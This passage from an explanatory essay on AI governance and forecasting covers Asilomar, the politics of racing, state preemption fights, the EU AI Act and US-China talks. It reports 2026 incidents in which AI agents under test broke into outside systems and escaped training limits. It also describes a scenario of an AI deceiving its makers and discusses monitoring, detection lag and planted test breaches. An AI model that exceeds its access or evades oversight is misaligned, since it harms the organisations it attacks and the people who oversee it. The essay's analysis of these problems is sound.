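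The biologists were also easier to organise than AI companies are. A fairly small number of laboratories could do the experiments, and many of the American ones depended on government grants, which the National Institutes of Health could withhold from anyone who broke its guidelines. AI companies pay for their own research, and no single funder has that power over both American and Chinese ones. Biologists wanted to publish their results, so a laboratory that ignored the pause would have had trouble getting credit for the work. An AI company can train a model in secret and profit from it without publishing the method.

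A critique reposted by the Center for Genetics and Society disputes that Asilomar is a good model even for biology. It argues that letting scientists govern themselves may win public acquiescence in the short run but has ultimately led to distrust. Self-government is harder to defend for AI companies because, unlike the Asilomar researchers, they have shareholders to satisfy.

### The incidents of 2026

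Several times in 2026, AI agents under test accessed outside computer systems without permission. The best-known case is the attack on Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July, in which METR found that about 700 OpenAI agents took part. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, but OpenAI did not work out that its own agents were probably responsible until 20 July, according to its technical report. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during tests dating back to April, Anadolu Agency reported.

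After the July attack, which OpenAI called a "warning shot", the company suspended its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training in which a model gets rewards for success) and tightened the controls around its research, according to *The Indian Express*. Meta also delayed its Muse agent over safety concerns. On 20 September, another OpenAI agent got past its limits during training, and the company stopped that run and soon paused much more of its work. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October.

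Someone who trusts trial and error can regard this as a success. The attacks did limited damage, and the companies admitted them and changed how they worked within weeks. The companies learned about weaknesses that no committee had predicted, and outsiders began to get more access to check their safety practices. Mark Zuckerberg argues that companies already have strong incentives to make AI safe, and Meta's delay is some evidence for this.

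Someone who distrusts trial and error could point out that Hugging Face disclosed the attack before OpenAI knew its own agents were behind it. OpenAI's new controls did not prevent another escape two months later. On this reading, the companies learned what their agents could do only after the agents had done it, and were lucky that the agents could not do more.

The pauses are weaker evidence of learning if the companies had other reasons for them. Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, lists several that cynics might suggest, such as keeping out competitors, limiting spending before going public, or coping with a shortage of computing power. He also acknowledges that the companies may have disliked what they saw. Changes in how quickly they catch their agents misbehaving would be better evidence than the pauses.

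### How to tell the difference

The two readings predict different things about later incidents.

| What to observe | If correction works | If warnings come too late |
|---|---|---|
| Who notices first | Usually the developer | Often the victim or another outsider |
| Time from the start to discovery | Gets shorter | Stays the same or grows |
| What happens after a fix | Similar failures become rare | Similar failures return in new forms |
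| Harm before anyone intervenes | Shrinks | Grows as models improve |

The events of 2026 don't fit neatly into either category. OpenAI seems to have dealt with the September escape faster than the July attack, but a similar failure had still happened again. Two incidents are too few to show a trend.

The time a company takes to discover an attack matters most in comparison with the time an agent would need to do permanent damage. In July, OpenAI took nine days from the start of the attack to identify its own agents. Suppose a swarm would currently need 30 days to do something irreversible, and that this time halves every four months as models improve. After about seven months, the swarm would need only nine days, and a company that had not become faster at discovering attacks would be too late. The 30 days and the halving time are guesses, but evaluators could try to estimate both in sealed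 tests.

A count of incidents can be misleading, because a company that stops looking will report fewer. Outside evaluators could correct for this by planting harmless imitation breaches without telling the people who monitor the agents. If the monitors caught 40 of 50 imitations and found 8 real breaches, they probably missed about 2 real ones. The estimate would be too low if the agents hid their breaches better than the evaluators hid the imitations.

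Companies and governments would also have to say beforehand what result would change their minds. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND that language models mostly drafted under the researchers' direction, recommends concrete triggers for reviewing a policy, such as AI having substantially automated more than half of AI research. It also warns that yearly reviews may be too slow. A company could add its own trigger, for example by committing to halt training if an outsider again discovers a breach before the company does.

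Even a long run of well-handled incidents would be weak evidence about the worst case. If each incident had a 10 percent chance of becoming a catastrophe, there would still be a 28 percent chance of getting through a dozen without one. It would take about 300 incidents without a catastrophe, all involving models of similar ability, to be reasonably confident that the chance was below 1 percent. That many incidents would be undesirable, and they could not accumulate when a much more capable model arrives every few months.

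## How belief in an invented future shapes forecasts and policy

Companies and governments also rely on forecasts, because past incidents provide little evidence about the worst case. Unlike a forecast of rain, a forecast about people can help make itself true or false by changing what they do. The sociologist Robert Merton explained how in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948), using the example of a sound bank that is rumoured to be about to fail. Depositors hurry to withdraw their money, the bank can't turn its loans into cash fast enough to pay them all, and it fails. Merton used the term only for beliefs that were false at first, but a self-fulfilling forecast now commonly means any forecast that comes true because people believe it and act on it.

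A self-defeating forecast becomes false because people believe it and act on it. Most people who warn of an AI catastrophe hope their warning will prevent it, but this makes the warning hard to judge afterwards. In the late 1990s programmers warned that many computers would fail on 1 January 2000 because they stored years as two digits. Companies and governments spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs, and very little went wrong, either because the repairs worked or because the danger had never been great. The economist John Quiggin pointed out that countries and small firms that had done almost nothing also had few problems, and he concluded that much of the spending was unnecessary. If the whole world slowed AI down and no catastrophe followed, nobody could make that comparison.

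### Forecasts with more than one right answer

A published forecast can be accurate even if people react to it, as Herbert Simon and, separately, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani showed in 1954. Simon's example was an election. Suppose a candidate would get 60 percent of the vote if nobody published a poll, but some voters like to help an underdog, so he loses a fifth of a point for each point by which the published forecast exceeds 50. A forecast of 60 percent would lower his vote to 58 percent, but a forecast of 58.3 percent would be correct.

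More generally, let f(x) be the result when the published forecast is x. The forecast is correct if

f(x) = x.

At least one such value exists if the result changes gradually with the forecast and stays within fixed limits, such as 0 and 100 percent, though there can be several.

Suppose two governments are each deciding whether to fund a $40 billion crash programme to build superintelligence. A government that holds back while its rival goes ahead suffers a loss it values at $100 billion, and avoiding this loss is the programme's only benefit. If a government thinks its rival will go ahead with probability p, it expects to lose $100 billion × p by holding back, so it funds its own programme when p is above 40 percent.

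If a forecaster whom both governments trust announces that a race is almost certain, both fund their programmes, and if she announces that one is very unlikely, neither does. Either forecast turns out to be correct, so her record wouldn't show whether she had foreseen a race or caused it. Her choice of forecast still matters, because a race costs each government $40 billion and puts neither ahead.

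The result also depends on how much each government expects to lose by falling behind. If officials believe that falling behind would cost $400 billion, they will fund the programme even if they see only a 10 percent chance that the rival will fund its own. If instead each government could detect the other's programme early enough to limit its loss to $30 billion, neither would spend $40 billion to avoid that loss, and a forecast of a race would be false no matter how many people believed it.

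### Timetables and promises

The best-known real case comes from the chip industry. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, noticed that the number of components on a chip had been doubling every year, and predicted that this would continue for a decade. In 1975 he revised the doubling period to two years. Chip makers came to treat Moore's law as a timetable. Each company assumed that its rivals would keep to it, and equipment makers had to know years ahead what to have ready. From the early 1990s the industry published roadmaps of what each new generation of chips would require. Moore came to call his law a self-fulfilling prophecy. When PARC's researchers counted on cheaper memory, they were extrapolating a trend that other engineers were working to continue.

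Belief can't explain all of the doubling, since it began before anyone had predicted it. Engineers also missed some of their targets. Around 2000, Intel expected its processors to run at 10 gigahertz within about a decade, but heat has kept them to little more than half that speed. A shared forecast helped companies coordinate on a pace that was physically possible, but it couldn't make a faster one possible.

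Forecasts also attract money and people. In *Promising Technology* (1993), Harro van Lente, a Dutch scholar of innovation, described how a promise becomes an obligation. Researchers say that a technology could do something valuable, and funders who believe them set up a programme with targets. To keep their funding, the researchers then have to meet the targets or at least seem likely to. *The Sociology of Expectations in Science and Technology* (2006), a review of such research by Mads Borup and colleagues, concluded that shared expectations bring in investment, help strangers coordinate and make work look legitimate before it has produced anything, but that disappointment often follows.

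In 1982 Japan began its Fifth Generation project, a ten-year plan to build computers that could reason and converse. The United States and Britain feared falling behind, and by the end of 1983 both had started large programmes of their own. The forecast of a race had come true almost at once, but none of the three countries got the machines its planners had promised. People can fulfil a forecast about their own spending much more reliably than one about what the spending will achieve.

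Investment is now far larger, which makes forecasts of advanced AI harder to interpret. Sarma and colleagues treat capital spending as a useful signal because investors are risking their own money. They also find it significant that surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power have all moved towards earlier dates. In the largest survey of AI researchers, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task moved from 2060 to 2047 in one year. But investors read forecasts, and some forecasting models use investment as an input. If an early forecast leads investors to buy more chips, and forecasters then bring their dates forward because of those chips, the spending and the new forecast are not independent evidence.

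Sarma and colleagues recommend asking how forecast dates would change under different investment or diplomatic policies. In the example of the two governments, a forecaster could then describe both outcomes and what leads to each, instead of announcing one and helping to bring it about.

### Talk of a race

Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who study AI risk at Cambridge, applied this reasoning to governments in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage: Rhetoric and Risks* (2018). They warned that talk of a race could do harm even if nobody was racing, because it discourages careful debate and cooperation. If the talk started a real race, developers would have a reason to neglect safety, and any winner might hold a dangerous amount of power. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh wanted researchers and politicians to describe AI as a shared project instead.

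That advice was easier to follow in 2018. American and Chinese companies now compete, and they would continue to even if politicians stopped mentioning it. But how politicians describe the prize still matters. When Trump says that "whoever wins AI wins", he describes a prize that only one country can have. In the example, this is like raising the loss from $100 billion to $400 billion. If coming second by six months meant only lower profits for a few years, a government could reasonably wait for much stronger evidence before joining a race.

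*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is a forecast that its authors hoped would not come true. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote it with Lifland and three others. In the scenario, a fictional American company automates most of its AI research during 2027, and China steals one of the company's models. Officials then learn that the newest system may be deceiving its makers, and they have to decide whether to slow down. In one ending they race on and the AI kills everyone, while in the other they slow down and people survive, but a small group gains enormous power. The authors considered 2027 the most likely single year for these events but thought they would probably happen later.

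Vice President JD Vance said in May 2025 that he had read the scenario. It could make readers more cautious if they focus on the deceptive AI, or give them a reason to secure the models and hurry if they focus on the Chinese spies. Nobody has measured which effect was stronger.

If 2027 passes without a catastrophe, critics can say that the scenario was wrong, and its writers can say that people listened. Both sides can avoid part of this dispute by checking the scenario's earlier steps, such as its claims about how much AI will speed up AI research. METR's study of Anthropic is relevant to those claims whether or not anyone heeded the warning.

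### If superintelligence is inevitable

The common argument that superintelligence is inevitable shows at most that no single company can prevent it. People usually reason that superintelligence is possible, that it would be immensely valuable, and that too many companies and countries could build it for anyone to stop them all. But a depositor in Merton's bank may also be right that the bank will fail whether or not he withdraws his savings, even though it fails because he and the others all withdraw theirs. Similarly, each laboratory may be right that its rivals would carry on without it, even though superintelligence would not arrive if they all stopped.

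The claim that superintelligence is coming whatever people do is also hard to reconcile with Kay's slogan. If it is true, the companies building superintelligence are only deciding who gets there first, not inventing the future. An accelerationist who believes both that people make the future and that nobody can stop AI has to explain why people can shape almost everything else about the future but cannot choose to wait.

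A more careful version, which avoids the contradiction, is that superintelligence will arrive eventually, but when it arrives, who builds it and how safe it is depend on what people do. Amodei seems to hold something like this view. But if people can change the date, inevitability is no argument against delay.

People have also left some feasible technologies undeveloped. After Dolly the sheep was born in 1996, many countries banned cloning human beings, and nobody has verifiably cloned a person since. This shows that a technology can be possible without being inevitable, but not that a ban on superintelligence would hold, because AI offers much more money and military power than cloning people does.

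### The American plan

The Trump administration built its policy on the idea of a race. It called its July 2025 plan *Winning the Race* and predicted in the opening pages that the country with the largest AI industry would set the world's standards and gain broad economic and military benefits. According to the text in ETO AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), officials were to examine whether state AI rules interfered with the Federal Communications Commission's work, and to review investigations that the Federal Trade Commission had begun under President Biden, in case these "unduly burden AI innovation".

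In this plan, private companies do the inventing, and the government helps them by speeding up permits for data centres and removing rules. The administration also recommended testing frontier models for threats to national security and funding research into how AI systems work and how to control them. But it took the race as given, and did not consider that announcing a national effort to win might persuade China to speed up.

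### State laws and the attempts to override them

The same fear of losing lay behind the administration's campaign against state AI laws. The Los Angeles Times article *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation* (2026) quotes David Sacks as saying that 50 sets of rules could "stifle innovation and jeopardize America's lead in the AI race". The White House wanted Congress to stop states from regulating how companies develop AI, but let them keep their general laws on fraud and child protection.

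None of the attempts to do this had become a federal statute by the end of November 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

| Date | Attempt | Result |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | A ten-year freeze on state AI laws, inside a budget bill | The Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1 |
| December 2025 | An executive order that set up a task force to sue states and withheld some broadband money | No court had ruled on Colorado's law before the state replaced it with a weaker one |
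| March 2026 | A White House request for a "minimally burdensome national standard" | Congress had not passed one |
| June 2026 | A House draft with a three-year freeze on state laws about building AI | 203 state lawmakers signed a letter against the freeze |
| July 2026 | An FTC proposal to treat conflicting state laws as overridden | Still a proposal |
| July 2026 | The Frontier Act, which would bar new state duties on risk disclosure, audits and incident reports | In November one of its two sponsors proposed letting stricter state laws stand |

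The industry's economic argument is itself a forecast. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) explains that about $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption. The estimate therefore depends almost entirely on the group's assumptions about how much state laws slow adoption and how much adoption raises productivity.

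Its president, Matt Schruers, argues more persuasively that small companies can't easily comply with rules that differ from state to state. Some states require websites to check their users' ages, for example, and some restrict the personal data that a company would need to do so. This is a good reason for a common standard on such matters, but a weaker one for frontier AI, because the main state laws on it put their heaviest duties on companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

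California's law on safety plans and incident reports usually gives such companies 15 days to report an incident. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has similar rules but allows only 72 hours. Illinois regulates particular uses of AI. Since January 2026, employers there may not use it in ways that discriminate against workers, and a 2025 law bars companies from offering therapy by AI alone. Companies still decide what to invent under the California and New York laws, but officials and the public learn more about it. Such disclosure prevents a catastrophe only if a dangerous model shows warning signs first and somebody acts on them.

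Opposition to federal control crosses party lines. In February 2026 the White House told Utah's senators that Republican Doug Fiefia's frontier AI bill was "unfixable". The bill failed in the state senate, and in June Fiefia beat a sitting senator in a primary with 69.5 percent of the vote, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports Fiefia's view that states are "laboratories of democracy", where lawmakers can try different rules and give Congress examples to build on. He objects to a three-year freeze because "three years is a lifetime in AI".

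Fiefia is applying trial and error to laws, where mistakes are much easier to reverse than a catastrophe. The House draft of June 2026 gives him some support, because its definition of catastrophic risk uses the same figures that California's law already used. According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), the draft defines it as a foreseeable risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion of damage.

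### Money and expectations in the midterms

Campaign money can also work through expectations. A lawmaker who thinks that regulating AI will bring millions of dollars in attack ads against her may keep quiet before any money is spent. Leading the Future is a super PAC, a political fund that can spend unlimited sums as long as it acts independently of candidates. It favours light federal regulation, and it began the 2026 election campaign by announcing that it had $140 million committed. Its donors include Greg Brockman of OpenAI and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. Its main opponent, Public First, supports stricter oversight. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026) reports that half of the $80 million raised by Public First's political arm came from Anthropic.

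Their best-known contest was a Democratic primary in Manhattan in June. Alex Bores, who wrote New York's RAISE Act, lost after Leading the Future spent $8 million against him, even though Public First had spent $15 million for him. After many OpenAI employees objected, Brockman withdrew a planned second donation of $25 million to Leading the Future.

In November, 41 of the 48 congressional candidates backed by Leading the Future won, with two races still undecided, as did 10 of the 17 backed by Public First, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. These numbers are a poor measure of influence, partly because Leading the Future had supported many candidates in safe seats. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler (2026), in *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn't stop winning*, also found that both groups had largely stopped supporting candidates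 directly by the general election. In addition, some winners don't share their backers' views. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertising that benefited Byron Donalds, the next governor of Florida, who then came out in favor of state AI regulation.

Voters may have changed lawmakers' expectations more than donors did. In an NBC exit poll, two-thirds said that AI would do society more harm than good. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to Biden, now expects members of Congress to fear voters on this question more than the industry's money. But many voters were angry about data centres, and 43 cities voted to restrict them. People can oppose data centres because of noise and higher electricity bills without having a view on how fast laboratories should train new models.

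The spending also suggests that the donors don't think AI's course is inevitable. If no law could slow AI down, there would be little point in paying to prevent one. They could repeat the race argument that American laws would only move the work to China, but that would still mean laws can affect who builds AI and when.

From January, Democrats will hold majorities in both houses of Congress. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Lori Trahan, the Frontier Act's Democratic sponsor, may go ahead without her Republican co-author, with a new version that would also add audits of recursive self-improvement. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so the 56 Democrats there would have to win over at least four Republicans, and Trump could still veto the result. Because blocking a law is much easier than passing one, this process favors people who are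 content with the present pace of AI development.

### A promise on one page

In September 2026, Trump rejected a slowdown and wrote that fears of AI "taking over the World" were "a HOAX". Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, collected more than 10,000 Twitter posts and found that attacks on AI-safety groups rose sharply after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. Johnston, who is critical of the industry, traced much of this to accounts with ties to the White House, a16z and Leading the Future, though some people with no known ties joined in. He looked for accounts that were already making such attacks, so his study can't show how many people the attacks persuaded.

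The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and six companies signed at the end of the month, is one page long and has four layers of control:

1. Each company monitors its models during training and use, and makes sure that they don't break into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works.
3. An outside auditor or evaluator checks it again.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and sees that the company fixes any problems.

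Trump called the voluntary accord "morally binding". Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that it has no common auditor or testing method, and the companies will work out the standards among themselves. So they invent both the technology and most of the rules for it. This is reasonable if each company would lose enough from its own accidents to be careful, but a company can cause far more harm than it could pay for. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Sacks praised the companies for "accepting responsibility", while Amodei called the accord only "a start".

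On the same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" where the law allows, and to propose a definition within 60 days. If officials define the term broadly, the ban on superintelligence that Bernie Sanders wants would appear to cover ordinary chatbots, and his opponents would find it much easier to dismiss.

### Europe's precaution

Article 191 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union bases EU environmental policy partly on the precautionary principle, and European courts have also applied the principle to public health. The European Commission's 2000 guidance requires precautionary measures to be proportionate, to consider costs and benefits, and to change as the science changes. This version of the principle is closer to the Rio Declaration than to the Wingspread Statement.

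The European Union's AI Act of 2024 rests mainly on the EU's power to regulate its internal market, but it takes a precautionary approach. The law sorts uses of AI by risk. It bans a few, such as scoring people by their social behaviour, and requires checks before a company sells a high-risk system, such as one that screens job applications. Companies may invent what they like, but lawmakers decide in advance which uses need proof of safety.

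To write a precautionary law, lawmakers have to foresee what AI will be used for, and the European Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act shows how hard that is. The draft focused on systems with a specific purpose and had no separate rules for general-purpose ones. After ChatGPT was released in 2022, lawmakers added duties for general-purpose models, with stricter ones for models trained with more than 10^25 operations. They did so while the technology was still fairly new, which is some evidence that a precautionary law can adapt.

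Europe has also delayed its own rules. The duties for high-risk systems were due to begin in August 2026, but the technical standards that companies needed were late, and European leaders worried about falling behind America and China. In July the Union postponed most of these duties to December 2027, and those for AI inside products such as medical devices to August 2028, according to *The National Law Review*. Some delay made sense because regulators can't enforce standards that haven't been written. But until the duties begin, companies can sell these systems without the checks that lawmakers had thought necessary, and the people judged by the systems bear the burden of the delay.

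### Washington and Beijing

America and China have begun to talk about AI while still competing over it. In September 2026 Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to hold a regular dialogue and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. Reuters' *US, China must stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation, rivalry* (2026) reports that Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, expected the two sides to exchange advice on testing advanced models before release. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports Bessent as saying that the two sides agreed, when they met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, that people should always take part in military decisions involving AI.

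The next day Trump announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails". He said of superintelligence, "Problem is, it may be too super." Two months earlier he had called such fears a hoax. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he did not say what the guardrails would be or when they would apply. He also wants to sell China only older chips. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports that Trump's government tightened its export controls days before the summit and that China threatened to retaliate.

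The incident channel could still prevent one kind of self-fulfilling forecast. If AI agents from an American company broke into a Chinese power grid, Chinese officials might assume that Washington had ordered it and strike back, starting the conflict they feared. A quick explanation might prevent this if they believed it. Much depends on what counts as an incident and who answers the call, questions that Stephen Wu, an investor, raises in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. The channel would do less about the race, because it wouldn't reveal whether either government had secretly begun a crash programme.

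The two leaders assume that the race will continue, but also that an accident or a misunderstanding would harm both countries. Under this approach, two governments decide how far everyone else's future can be negotiated. Countries that don't build frontier models share the risk but have no place in the talks.

### Choosing what to fund

Governments can also try to invent a particular future by paying for it. In 2020 the American government committed more than $10 billion to Operation Warp Speed, a programme for Covid-19 vaccines. It chose several candidates and paid companies to manufacture doses before anyone knew whether they worked, accepting that some of the money would go to vaccines that failed. It was much more careful with people's health, and regulators waited for trials with tens of thousands of volunteers before they allowed general use. They authorised the first vaccine that December.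 The policy was neither hands-off, since officials picked the technologies, nor precautionary in the usual sense, since they hurried and accepted financial risk.

Solar power shows how subsidies can make a forecast true. From 2000, Germany guaranteed high prices for solar electricity for 20 years. Manufacturers expected steady demand, so they built larger factories and learned to make panels more cheaply. China later did the same on a far greater scale. Panel prices fell by roughly 90 percent in the 2010s. Early forecasts that solar power would become cheap came true partly because German households had paid extra for it.

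A government could do the same for AI safety, or for the defensive technologies that Vitalik Buterin recommends. In 2024 ARIA, a British agency that funds ambitious research, launched a £59 million programme to develop mathematical guarantees of how AI systems will behave. The House draft of June 2026 would give the American centre that tests frontier models $300 million over three years. That is $100 million a year, one three-thousandth of what Jones's calculations would usually justify, though safety research also gets money from other sources.

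Officials can choose badly, as the planners of the Fifth Generation project did, and taxpayers who never use a technology still pay for it. But taxpayers can vote out the officials who chose it, which they can't do to the board of an AI company.
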